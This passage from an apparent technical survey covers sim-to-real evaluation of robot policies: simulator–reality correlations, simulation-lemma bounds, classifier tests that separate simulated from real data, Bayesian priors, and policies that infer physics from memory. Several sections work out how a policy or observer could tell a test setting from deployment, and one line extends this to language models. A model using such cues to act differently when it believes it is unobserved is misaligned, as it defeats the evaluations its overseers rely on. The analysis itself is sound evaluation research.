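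Several groups have since reported much higher correlations. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a workspace from a short video and used the result as a simulator. They tested three policies, trained on real demonstrations, on two tasks: putting a block into a bowl, and putting a banana and a peach onto a plate. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.98 for the block and 0.99 for the fruit, with an MMRV of 0 on both. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, except for one policy that scored equally low in both settings on the fruit task.

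These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. If three policies had unrelated, normally distributed scores in simulation and reality, $r$ would reach 0.98 about 6% of the time, and the order would match by luck one time in six. Sato and colleagues ran 15 trials per policy and task, so one trial changes a score by 6.7 points, and the reported offset amounts to one or two trials. Five of the six simulated scores were lower than the real ones and none was higher, so the simulator probably does underestimate performance somewhat, but 7 to 14 points is a rough estimate.

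*MolmoSpaces* (2026) uses a much larger real sample for picking up objects, comparing its simulated scores with results from 752 real picking tasks in RoboArena, which ranks general-purpose policies by their performance on real robots. Pearson's $r$ was 0.96, and the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of scores, was 0.98. Correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but with fewer real episodes and wider error bars. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four types of policy across three tasks and several levels of difficulty, with points close to the line where simulated and real scores are equal. That closeness matters more than the correlation because it means the drops were also small. Differences in difficulty across the tasks and levels may account for part of the correlation.

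Aljalbout and colleagues report in their survey that success rate is the common measure for walking robots. They discuss metrics for these robots but don't give a correlation between simulated and real scores. A robot that stumbles and recovers at every step can have the same success rate as one that walks smoothly, although only the smooth one is likely to cope with a wetter floor. Total reward, or a task-specific quantity such as the distance left to the goal, reflects more of this difference.

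Another problem is that a reported drop may be measured entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies in the CARLA driving simulator with perfect overhead maps of the surroundings as input. A real van has no such map and must reconstruct one from its camera. On ten routes in CARLA, the best of the transferred policies succeeded 57% of the time with perfect maps and direct control, 37% with controls suited to a real vehicle, and 27% with both those controls and reconstructed maps. The last figure represents 8 successes in 30 episodes.

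The order of the policies changed too. A rival policy had the highest success rate with perfect inputs, 63%, but fell to 20% with the deployable ones. The two policies differ by only two episodes out of 30 in the final setup, so the new order is uncertain, but the rival clearly lost its original lead. Huang and colleagues then drove a real van, capped at 15 km/h in initial testing, in three scenarios where it followed a car, avoided an obstacle and stopped at a stop sign. The drives show that the policy can run on a real vehicle, but the 30-point drop measures only the effect of realistic inputs and controls inside the simulator, not any further effect of real roads.

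### Learned video simulators

Some newer simulators replace the physics engine with a neural network trained on video. The network generates the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. A language model that can process video often classifies the simulated robot's attempt as a success or failure.

*RoboWorld* (2026) runs the policy inside such a simulator in a closed loop, so each generated image affects the policy's next action. Across eight policies, the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real RoboArena leaderboard and a Spearman correlation of 0.970. The correlation increased with the number of simulated trials. GPT-4o judged success. A judge that is equally lenient with every policy would barely affect the correlation, so the high correlation does not show that the absolute scores are right.

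*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports similar numbers from an easier test. Its model, HF-WM, receives the first image of each session and the policy's recorded actions. Across six policies with 90 sessions each, its success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an MMRV of 0.002. The test is easier because it replays recorded actions, so the policy never has to act on a generated image. If those actions close the gripper beside the cup, the model only has to show the gripper missing the cup.

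*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares policies on four tasks from 20 starting positions each. Simulated and real scores show strong positive correlations, but the simulated scores are slightly higher, the opposite of the offset in DREAM. The starting positions came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. Unfamiliar ones would be a harder test and probably more relevant to deployment.

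A high correlation can also come from comparing a model with another simulator instead of with reality. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.99 for a model trained on about 30,000 hours of robot demonstrations, but that is its correlation with LIBERO, a physics simulator. The model's correlation with reality depends on LIBERO's, though the two need not be equal. If LIBERO's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with reality on the same policies, the figure Kadian and colleagues found in the competition settings they tested, the model's correlation with reality could be at most about 0.32. Davies and colleagues also acknowledge that the model trails others in fine-grained local calibration.

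### The simulation lemma

Correlations summarise results for policies already tested in both settings. The simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's (2002) work on exploration, applies to any policy, tested or not. It bounds the difference between simulated and real return using the simulator's error at a single step.

The lemma measures that error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. Suppose the two settings share the same states, rewards and starting point, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma$. If the simulated and real distributions of the next state are never more than $\epsilon$ apart in total variation, then for every policy $\pi$

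$$|J_s(\pi)-J_r(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof bounds the error from a single time step, then sums over all steps. At each step, the simulator can misplace at most $\epsilon$ of the probability. The most the policy can lose as a result is all the reward it could have collected afterwards, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$, discounted once. One step therefore contributes at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same error can occur at every later step, so the discounted sum multiplies this bound by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

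With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the largest possible return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. One step contributes at most $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.99$ to the error, and all steps together contribute at most $0.99 \times 100 = 99$. So if a simulator is 99% right at every step, its score is only guaranteed to be within 99 points of the true score on a scale from 0 to 100, which rules out almost nothing.

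Part of the trouble is a loose proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% of probability at every step forever, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. They keep track of how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$, which gives

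$$|J_s(\pi)-J_r(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

On the same numbers, the bound falls from 99 to 49.7. It can't go lower without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Their system earns 1 at every step forever in one setting, but in the other it has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down and earning nothing from then on. The returns are 100 and 50.3. Lowering the bound to 5 would require a one-step error of about 0.0005.

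*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that better guarantees must come from training simulators differently rather than from a sharper analysis. One option is to average the error over only the states and actions the policy encounters in simulation, as in the version of the lemma used in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023). A simulator could then model liquids poorly without weakening the guarantee for a policy that never interacts with them.

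Total variation can exaggerate the gap between simulated and real motion because it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a push always moves the real puck to one exact spot and the simulated puck to another a tenth of a millimetre away. The two outcomes never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the simulated puck had flown off the table. The lemma then guarantees nothing, even if a tenth of a millimetre has no effect on the task.

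A related bound applies when engineers find the best policy in simulation and then deploy it, as they usually do. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) states that over episodes of $H$ steps, such a policy earns at most $2H^2\epsilon$ less reward than the best policy for the real environment. With 100 steps and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound allows a loss of 200 on a task where the total reward is at most 100.

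Transfer can succeed even when the guarantee is weak, and a simulator can still be useful when direct transfer fails. In a real puck-pushing task, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that a policy transferred directly from simulation solved none of six trials. They also used the simulator to train exploration policies, which move the puck in varied ways, and continued learning from the data these policies collected on the real robot. This approach solved all six trials. The simulator was too inaccurate to produce a policy that could solve the real task without further training, but accurate enough to train the arm to reach the puck and move it.

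### Accurate predictions from a recognisable simulator

A simulator has predictive validity if policies' scores in it predict their scores in the real world. It is indistinguishable from reality if no observer, given the same kind of data from both, can tell them apart better than chance. Indistinguishability is a much stronger property, and none of the correlations above measures it.

If success means the same thing in both settings, a 20-point drop in success rate implies a total variation distance of at least 0.20 between simulated and real episodes, because total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events and success is one such event. The best possible classifier, given complete episodes including the outcome, would label at least 60% of an even mixture of simulated and real episodes correctly. A drop of zero places no upper limit on its accuracy, since the success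 rates could be identical even if every simulated image had a green border that real images lacked.

The simulator in DREAM, for example, models the physics of only the robot, the movable objects and a ground plane. Everything else in the workspace is a rendered background, so the simulated arm would pass through a shelf that a real arm would hit. This doesn't affect success rates on tasks that keep the arm over the table, but a policy could identify the simulator by deliberately swinging the arm at the shelf once.

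Errors can also cancel in the average, as the false successes and false failures did in the replayed episodes of *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation*. An observer who could compare matched episodes would have evidence of a difference that doesn't show up in the average.

Small differences also accumulate over an episode. With a one-step error of 0.01, a classifier that sees a single transition from the same state and action is right at most 50.5% of the time. In the breakdown example from Lobel and Parr, observing 100 steps raises that limit to 82%, because 63% of episodes in the unreliable setting contain a breakdown and no episodes in the other setting do. A policy with a long memory could in principle use the same evidence.

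Engineers often have good reason to leave differences between the simulator and reality alone when they don't affect a policy's score. Removing them takes computing time and doesn't help someone who only wants to rank policies. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which a model that was accurate mainly in high-reward situations led to better control than one with uniform accuracy. Measuring how recognisable the simulator is requires comparing simulated and real data directly, for example with image-similarity scores or classifier-based distances.

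The distinction matters when a policy's behaviour depends on a cue that separates simulation from reality. Simulator 2 ranked policies A, B, C and D perfectly. If we add an invented policy E, which succeeds 80% of the time when the images look rendered and never when they look real, the correlation falls from 1.00 to −0.18 and MMRV rises from 0 to 0.54, even though the simulator hasn't changed. The first four policies ignored the cue, so their results couldn't show how well the simulator would predict a policy that used it. The same limit applies to forecasts of how language models will behave once deployed.

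## Testing whether a classifier can separate simulated from real data

Image-similarity scores are one way to measure how recognisable a simulator is. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which Aljalbout and colleagues list, compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images. Such scores have no natural unit and leave out motion, force and timing. A classifier two-sample test can use all the data the policy receives, and its result is how often a domain classifier correctly labels that data as simulated or real.

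### Running the test

In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) set out a procedure that works for any two samples. To apply it to the pushing robot, a team would first collect matched data by starting the simulated and real arms with the puck in the same places, running the same policy towards the same targets, and recording exactly what the policy receives. Matching matters because Aljalbout and colleagues define the perception gap as the average divergence between simulated and real observations of the same state.

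The team labels the simulated recordings 0 and the real ones 1, then splits them into training and test sets, keeping all frames from an episode in the same set. Suppose each episode has its own lighting, drawn from the same range in simulation and reality. If frames from the same episode appear in both sets, a flexible classifier can memorise which lighting went with which label and score close to 100%, although the two sources are identical. If the test set contains only new episodes, the classifier scores about 50%.

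After training the classifier, the team measures its balanced accuracy on the held-out episodes, which is the average of the share of real data labelled real and the share of simulated data labelled simulated. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when the samples differ in size. With 9,000 simulated frames and 1,000 real ones, a classifier that labels every frame simulated has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

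The last step is to compare the classifier's test accuracy with chance. If both samples come from the same source, and the test set has $n$ independent examples in equal numbers from each, the accuracy has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. With 400 examples, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so luck alone would produce an accuracy above 54.1% only about 5% of the time. A larger test set makes a small difference easier to detect. If a classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula gives a 26% chance of detecting the difference with 100 test examples and a 94% chance with 1,000.

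Frames from one episode are not independent, and treating them as if they were can easily make a chance result look significant. For example, a classifier might be 58% accurate on 40 held-out episodes of 100 frames each. If all 4,000 frames were independent, that accuracy would be ten standard deviations above chance. But if the classifier tends to label all the frames of an episode the same way, there are effectively only 40 independent examples, and 58% is one standard deviation above chance.

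A permutation test, which *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) mentions as an alternative, doesn't require the team running it to guess the effective number of examples. The team shuffles the simulated and real labels among whole episodes, retrains and retests the classifier, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs in which the classifier does at least as well as it did with the true labels.

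Accuracy also discards some of the information in the classifier's probabilities. If a classifier gives every simulated frame a 45% probability of being real and every real frame 49%, it labels everything simulated and scores 50%, even though a threshold between 45% and 49% would separate the two sources completely. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) therefore uses the probabilities instead of accuracy and reports a more powerful test. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) ranks the examples by the classifier's output and tests whether one sample ranks higher.

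Overall accuracy can also miss rare differences. Suppose 1% of real images contain a lens flare that the simulator never produces, and the images are otherwise identical. The best possible balanced accuracy is 50.5%, and a test based on accuracy would need about 62,000 images to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting flares would reveal it with 1,000 images from each source, since about ten real images and no simulated ones would have a flare. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) argues more generally that a probability of 1/2 can be a poor cutoff for labelling an example real.

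### What the accuracy measures

The best possible balanced accuracy depends only on the total variation distance between the two sources. Let $P_s$ and $P_r$ be the distributions of simulated and real data, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that a classifier labels real. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big[P_r(A) + 1 - P_s(A)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P_r(A)-P_s(A)\big].$$

To maximise this, the classifier should put an input in $A$ whenever that input is more probable under $P_r$ than under $P_s$. The difference in brackets is then as large as it can be, and the largest difference in probability over all sets is, by definition, the total variation distance. So

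$$\text{best balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_s,P_r).$$

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the equivalent result for the error rate and calls it folklore. Suppose a puck slides a short, medium or long distance with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in simulation, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in reality. The best classifier labels short slides simulated and long ones real, and can label medium ones either way. The total variation distance is 0.3, so this classifier is right 65% of the time.

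A trained classifier may not be the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit on how well simulated and real data can be separated. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that if a classifier's expected accuracy is $a$ on an even mixture of two distributions, the total variation distance between them is at least $2a-1$. An accuracy of 65% implies a distance of at least 0.3, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% implies nothing about the distance, because a better classifier might still separate the data.

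No procedure can estimate total variation reliably from finite samples of arbitrary continuous data. Joint angles recorded to enough decimal places never repeat, so a rule that memorised the sample would separate any two samples perfectly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, avoid the problem with the A-distance, which counts only the distinctions that a chosen family of classifiers can draw. Finding the best classifier in the family is usually too hard to compute, so researchers train one and use its error $\epsilon$ in

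$$\hat d_A = 2(1-2\epsilon),$$

which is known as the proxy A-distance. A classifier that guesses has an error of 1/2 and a proxy distance of 0, and a perfect one has a distance of 2. With the best possible classifier, the proxy would equal twice the total variation distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, who train features to defeat a domain classifier, measure $\epsilon$ on data held out from its training.

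Testing a classifier on held-out data gives a much tighter error guarantee than reusing the data it was fitted to. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) bounds how far the distance measured on a sample can fall below the true distance when researchers pick the classifier that best fits that same sample. For linear classifiers on 200 features, with 1,000 examples from each domain, the bound at 95% confidence is more than 4, although the distance itself cannot exceed 2. Testing a single, already trained classifier on 1,000 new independent examples measures its accuracy to within about three percentage points.

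In the earlier of the two papers, Ben-David and colleagues computed the proxy for financial news and biomedical abstracts, using half a million words of each. They wanted to train a part-of-speech tagger on the news and use it to label words in the abstracts as nouns, verbs and so on. Each representation below describes the same text. The accuracies are calculated from the formula.

| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Implied accuracy of the domain classifier | Tagging error on the abstracts |
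|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 95% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 56% | 56.1% |
| Projection based on words' links to features common in both domains | 0.211 | 55% | 21.6% |

The classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 55% even though the text stayed the same. A result near chance therefore applies only to the representation and kind of classifier tested. A team that wants to know whether its simulator is recognisable should give the classifier the same inputs as the policy, over the same length of history. Hiding the domain is also not enough to make a representation useful. The random projection hid the domain almost as well as the third representation but more than doubled the tagging error.

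### False positives from the way data are collected

For policies that use cameras, a classifier will probably separate simulated from real data with high accuracy. Lei and colleagues trained a small network that told the two domains apart with about 100% accuracy from the embeddings of co-trained policies. Those embeddings are computed from the observations, so a classifier given the observations directly could do at least as well. However, high accuracy doesn't show which differences the classifier relies on, and they may have nothing to do with simulation.

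File format is the simplest example. Suppose a team saves simulated images uncompressed and real ones as JPEGs. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of eight by eight pixels and leaves faint edges between them, so a classifier can score close to 100% by detecting the edges. A deployed policy that receives images straight from the camera never encounters this cue. Converting the real files to an uncompressed format doesn't remove the edges, so the team has to record both simulated and real images at the point where they enter the policy. It can check for the problem by compressing half of the simulated images and training a classifier to separate them from the other half.

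Differences in camera position are harder to interpret, because the policy does encounter them. If the real camera sits 2 cm to the left of its simulated counterpart and a metre from the table, objects shift by about 11 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. A classifier can easily detect that shift, and a policy could use it too. But the classifier has learned to recognise one camera mount. It would label a simulation with the camera moved 2 cm to the left as real, and might label another laboratory's robot as simulated. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, the team can vary the camera position in both sources, or test the classifier on a real setup that supplied none of its training data.

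A different mix of tasks in the simulated and real data can produce a false positive even when images and movements are simulated perfectly. Suppose half of the simulated episodes are pushes and half are lifts, while 80% of the real ones are pushes because lifting wears out the gripper. A classifier that labels pushes real and lifts simulated correctly labels 80% of the real episodes and 50% of the simulated ones, a balanced accuracy of 65%. Training and testing separately within each task removes this effect.

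A useful control is to run the whole test on two sets of real data, recorded on different days or by different operators. If the classifier separates Monday's episodes from Tuesday's with 70% accuracy, then 70% accuracy in separating simulated from real episodes is unremarkable. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran a similar control on photographs of faces. Their neural-network test distinguished positive from negative expressions in 99.7% of runs, and found a difference in only 0.2% of runs when both samples mixed the two. They also recommend looking at the examples the classifier labels most confidently, which can reveal a cue such as a missing shadow or a strip of tape on the real table.

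### How weak evidence builds up

Small differences add up fast, as with the timing of sensor readings. Suppose the interval between readings varies randomly with the same spread in simulation and reality, but averages 0.1 standard deviations longer in reality. If the intervals are normally distributed, the best rule labels an interval real when it is longer than the midpoint between the two averages. That midpoint is 0.05 standard deviations from each average, so the rule is right with probability $\Phi(0.05)$, or about 52%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

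Averaging $n$ independent readings leaves the difference unchanged but divides the random spread by $\sqrt n$. The accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt n}{2}\right).$$

With 1,000 readings this is $\Phi(1.58)$, or about 94%. The puck-pushing policy takes 40 seconds, or ten episodes, to collect that many. If its memory is cleared between episodes, the policy has at most 100 readings and can reach only 69%, though an engineer with the logs of all ten episodes could reach 94%.

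Correlation between readings has a similar effect. If 1,000 correlated readings carry as much information as 100 independent ones, the accuracy is again $\Phi(0.5)$, about 69%. Surprisingly little correlation is enough. When every pair of readings has a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which equals 100 for $n=1000$ and $\rho=0.009$. A shared error of this kind could come from a clock that runs slightly slow for a whole session. More readings barely help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, here 111, which limits the accuracy to 70% however long the session lasts. Errors that are correlated only with their neighbours slow the accumulation of evidence but don't stop it. A correlation of about 0.82 between successive readings, fading with distance, would also reduce 1,000 readings to about 100, but ten thousand would then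 be worth about 1,000.

### Prior odds

All the accuracies so far assume an even mixture of simulated and real data. An observer judging whether the current episode is real must also consider how common real episodes are. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds that the episode is real equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the episode is real divided by its probability if the episode is simulated.

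Suppose there are 99 simulated episodes for every real one, and the evidence favours reality by 20 to 1. The odds are then

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 20=\frac{20}{99},$$

and the probability that the episode is real is $20/(20+99)$, or about 17%. The evidence has raised it from 1%, but simulation is still almost five times as likely. Reaching an even chance would take evidence of 99 to 1.

The timing signal illustrates how long that takes. Log-likelihood ratios add across independent readings, and each real reading adds $0.1^2/2=0.005$ on average. A typical run of real readings therefore reaches a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 after about 600 readings, or 24 seconds, and 99 to 1 after about 920. After 1,000 readings, the ratio is typically about 150 to 1 and the probability that the readings are real is about 60%, although 1,000 readings are enough to classify runs with 94% accuracy when half of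 them are real.

With uneven odds, even good evidence may be useless for deciding on a label. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) extends the identity between error and total variation to unequal weights. If $p_s$ and $p_r$ are the probability densities of the data and $w_s$ and $w_r$ the shares of each source, the lowest possible error is

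$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12\int\big|w_s\,p_s(x)-w_r\,p_r(x)\big|\,dx.$$

If 99% of the observations are simulated and 1% are real, and no observation is more than 99 times as likely in real data as in simulated data, the integral equals 0.98 and the lowest possible error is 1%. A classifier that always answers "simulated" has the same error.

The choice of prior can matter more than the evidence, and the right prior is often unclear. A team might train a policy on 99 simulated episodes for every real one, then install it on robots that run for years. Only 1% of the training episodes are real, but nearly all the episodes in which the policy ever acts may be. Evidence that favors "real" by 20 to 1 gives a 17% probability that an episode is real if the prior is 1%, and over 99.9% if the prior is 99%. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of simulated and real examples has a prior of one half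 built into its output, so anyone who reads that output as the probability of being deployed has to correct it for the actual prior first.

### Separating dynamics from visited states

If a classifier separates real transitions (state, action, next state) from simulated ones, the dynamics may differ, or the real robot may simply have spent more time in some states than the simulated one, as with the mix of pushes and lifts. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these causes with a pair of classifiers, in a method called DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers).

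One classifier receives the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The other receives only $s$ and $a$. By Bayes' rule, the odds from the full transition are

$$\frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a,s')}=\frac{P_r(s'\mid s,a)}{P_s(s'\mid s,a)}\times\frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a)}.$$

The second factor on the right covers everything about which states and actions each data set contains, including how much data there is from each source. It is also exactly what the classifier without the next state estimates. Dividing by it and taking logarithms leaves

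$$\Delta r=\log\frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a,s')}-\log\frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a)}=\log\frac{P_r(s'\mid s,a)}{P_s(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

If the dynamics are the same, $\Delta r$ is zero however different the visited states are.

Suppose the real data contain four times as many pushes near the table's edge as the simulated data, and after one such push the puck slides a distance that is half as likely in reality as in simulation. With equal amounts of real and simulated data, the odds that the transition is real are 4 to 1 based on the state and action alone, and 2 to 1 based on the full transition. A single classifier would label the transition real, even though the slide itself is evidence of simulation, because $\Delta r=\log(2/4)=-0.69$.

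Eysenbach and colleagues train the policy in the simulator on the usual reward plus $\Delta r$, which penalises transitions that are more likely in the simulator than in the target setting. In a grid world where only the target setting had an obstacle, a policy trained on the usual reward ran straight into it, while one trained on the corrected reward went around it. The method performed considerably worse on a simulated arm with a broken joint when it lacked the classifier for states and actions.

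The classifier also needs to see the action. In another grid world, the effects of "up" and "down" were swapped in one location. The data came from a policy that chose actions at random, so movements between locations were equally common in both settings, and only the action revealed the difference. DARC succeeded in 80% of trials, while an earlier method whose classifier did not receive the action succeeded in none. Likewise, a domain classifier trained on video alone can miss a difference that would be plain from the video and motor commands together.

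Recording $\Delta r$ during training also shows when a policy starts to exploit a simulator. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the broken-joint arm for 100,000 steps on the ordinary reward, in a simulator where the joint worked. $\Delta r$ fell steadily as the policy learned to rely on that joint. After they added $\Delta r$ to the reward, $\Delta r$ rose again and reached zero after about a million steps, when the transitions the policy still made no longer distinguished the two settings.

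The target setting in the control experiments was always another simulation, so the results are not evidence that DARC transfers to real hardware. On three of the four more complex tasks, DARC matched or beat reinforcement learning in the target setting with 5 to 10 times less experience there. The method also requires a simulator that can produce every transition that can occur in reality, and its guarantee assumes that the best policy for the target earns similar rewards in both settings. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) argues that a large difference in dynamics can break DARC's assumptions and badly reduce performance in the target.

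$\Delta r$ requires less when it is used only for measurement, but it still depends on two well-fitted classifiers. Eysenbach and colleagues had to add noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent overfitting to the few transitions from the target. The recorded state also has to be complete. If it includes the puck's position but not its speed, and the real pucks move faster, the longer slides will affect $\Delta r$ as a difference in friction would.

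If the state is complete and both settings start episodes the same way, summing $\Delta r$ over an episode gives the episode's log-likelihood ratio. The policy's action probabilities cancel because the same policy acts in both settings. If $\Delta r$ averaged 0.005 per real transition, the dynamics would be as informative as the timing signal, and the likelihood ratio would typically reach 20 to 1 after about 600 steps.

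### Detectors trained only on simulation

DARC and the two-sample test both need real data. A team that has none yet can train a novelty detector on simulated episodes alone. The team then runs the detector on new simulated episodes and adds up its prediction errors for each one. It sets the alarm threshold so that, say, 5% of these totals exceed it, and installs the detector on the robot.

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal episodes that trigger it, and the miss rate is the share of abnormal episodes that don't. Reported rates are easy to misread because what counts as normal depends on the detector's purpose. An alarm during an ordinary episode on a healthy real robot is correct if the goal is to detect deployment, but a false alarm if the goal is to detect faults.

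A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per episode. If the rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, 63% of normal 100-step episodes will contain at least one false alarm. Keeping the per-episode rate at 5% requires a per-step rate of about 0.05%.

Many papers summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with a single score, the probability that it ranks a random abnormal reading above a random normal one. The detector that Mittag and colleagues cite fell from 0.90 to 0.54 once the comparison controlled for timing. If these are scores of that kind, and normal and abnormal readings follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a threshold with 5% false alarms would miss about 43% of the abnormal readings at a score of 0.90 and 93% at 0.54. These miss rates are calculated from those assumptions, not measured, but they show that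 a detector with a high score can still miss many abnormal readings.

A detector that catches every real episode can still produce mostly false alarms when real episodes are rare. If it also flags 5% of simulated episodes, an alarm is 20 times as likely in a real episode as in a simulated one. But with 99 simulated episodes for each real one, 83% of the alarms would come from simulated episodes.

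A domain classifier can identify some real data that a novelty detector would miss. Suppose training covers friction coefficients evenly from 0.1 to 5, and the real table always has a coefficient between 0.15 and 0.17. A detector that looks for unfamiliar friction would flag nothing, because every real value falls within the training range. But only 0.4% of simulated episodes fall in that narrow band, so a classifier that has learned the band from real examples and can infer friction accurately would reach a balanced accuracy of 99.8%. It would fail on a table with different friction, because it has only learned to recognise the friction of the first.

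Testing a novelty detector on a real robot requires at least three groups of episodes: new simulated episodes under the training conditions, simulated episodes with physics outside the training range, and ordinary real episodes on several tables. If the detector responds as often to the altered simulation as to the real episodes, it is only detecting novelty. The number of real episodes limits what the test can establish, because a detector that misses none of thirty could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%.

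## Testing whether the policy itself tells the two apart

A domain classifier learns to separate simulated data from real data because it is trained on labelled examples of both. A policy learns only from a reward or from demonstrations, so training encourages it to distinguish two situations only if they call for different actions. A policy trained entirely in simulation never encounters reality during training, but it does encounter many versions of the simulator, and it can earn more reward by inferring which one it is in.

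### How a policy with memory estimates physics

Suppose the pushing robot must release the puck so that it slides 10 cm to the target. A puck released at speed $v$ slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is gravity. The surfaces that Yu, Bauza and colleagues measured had average coefficients from 0.12 to 0.29, so the right release speed ranges from 0.49 to 0.75 metres per second. A policy that cannot distinguish the surfaces might use 0.62 on all of them. The puck would go 6 cm too far on the smoothest surface and stop 3 cm short on the roughest.

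A policy with memory can do better after one shove, because the puck has slid either 16 cm or 7 cm and the friction can be inferred from that distance. Network weights that retain this distance in memory lead to better second shoves and more reward, so training favours them even without any explicit information about friction. Other parameters also have observable effects. A heavier puck makes the arm fall further behind its commanded path during a push, and a delay makes the arm start late even when it is touching nothing.

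*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) distinguishes explicit system identification, which estimates physically meaningful parameters, from implicit system identification, which compresses recent history into a vector that helps to choose actions. A recurrent policy does the second by updating its memory $m_t$ at every step from its previous memory, the new observation $z_t$ and its last action:

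$$m_t = f(m_{t-1},\, z_t,\, a_{t-1}).$$

### The Rubik's Cube hand and Rapid Motor Adaptation

Two older projects established that policies trained this way estimate physics. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent policy that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered hand. An algorithm widened the ranges of the simulator's parameters as the policy improved. The best policy completed a full scramble of 26 face rotations and 17 flips in 2 of 10 trials on the real hand, using a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles.

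The policy never received the cube's size or mass. To find out whether its memory contained them, Akkaya and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the memory whether a parameter was above or below average. They tested this probe in simulated environments with newly drawn values. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of an episode, but as the hand handled the cube, it rose above 80% for size and stayed between 50% and 60% for mass. They suggest that mass matters less than size when turning a face. A policy that reoriented a plain block by tossing it stored more information about mass.

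A finer version of the probe sorted cube size into eight equal bins, which gives an uncertainty of 3 bits before any evidence. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds and levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely bins. The policy seems to have narrowed the possible sizes by about half and then stopped, presumably because a more exact estimate would not have improved its grip.

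*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) separates estimating the environment from controlling the robot. The method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, first trains a walking policy in simulation with access to 17 numbers about the environment, including the payload, the friction and the strength of each of the robot's 12 motors. An encoder compresses these into eight numbers that the policy uses. The real robot cannot measure the 17, so another network learns, also in simulation, to estimate the eight from the last half-second of states and actions.

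In simulated tests, the full system succeeded 73.5% of the time. Removing the estimating network lowered the full system's success rate to 52.1%, while replacing the network's estimates with the true values raised it only to 76.2%. A version that estimated the 17 physical parameters directly succeeded 56.5% of the time.

A policy sometimes can't recover the exact physical parameters and doesn't need them. Friction resists a slow push on a puck of mass $m$ with a force of $\mu m g$, so doubling the mass and halving the friction coefficient $\mu$ leaves the force unchanged. A policy that only pushes slowly can't distinguish the two cases from its history, but it doesn't need to because the same push works in both.

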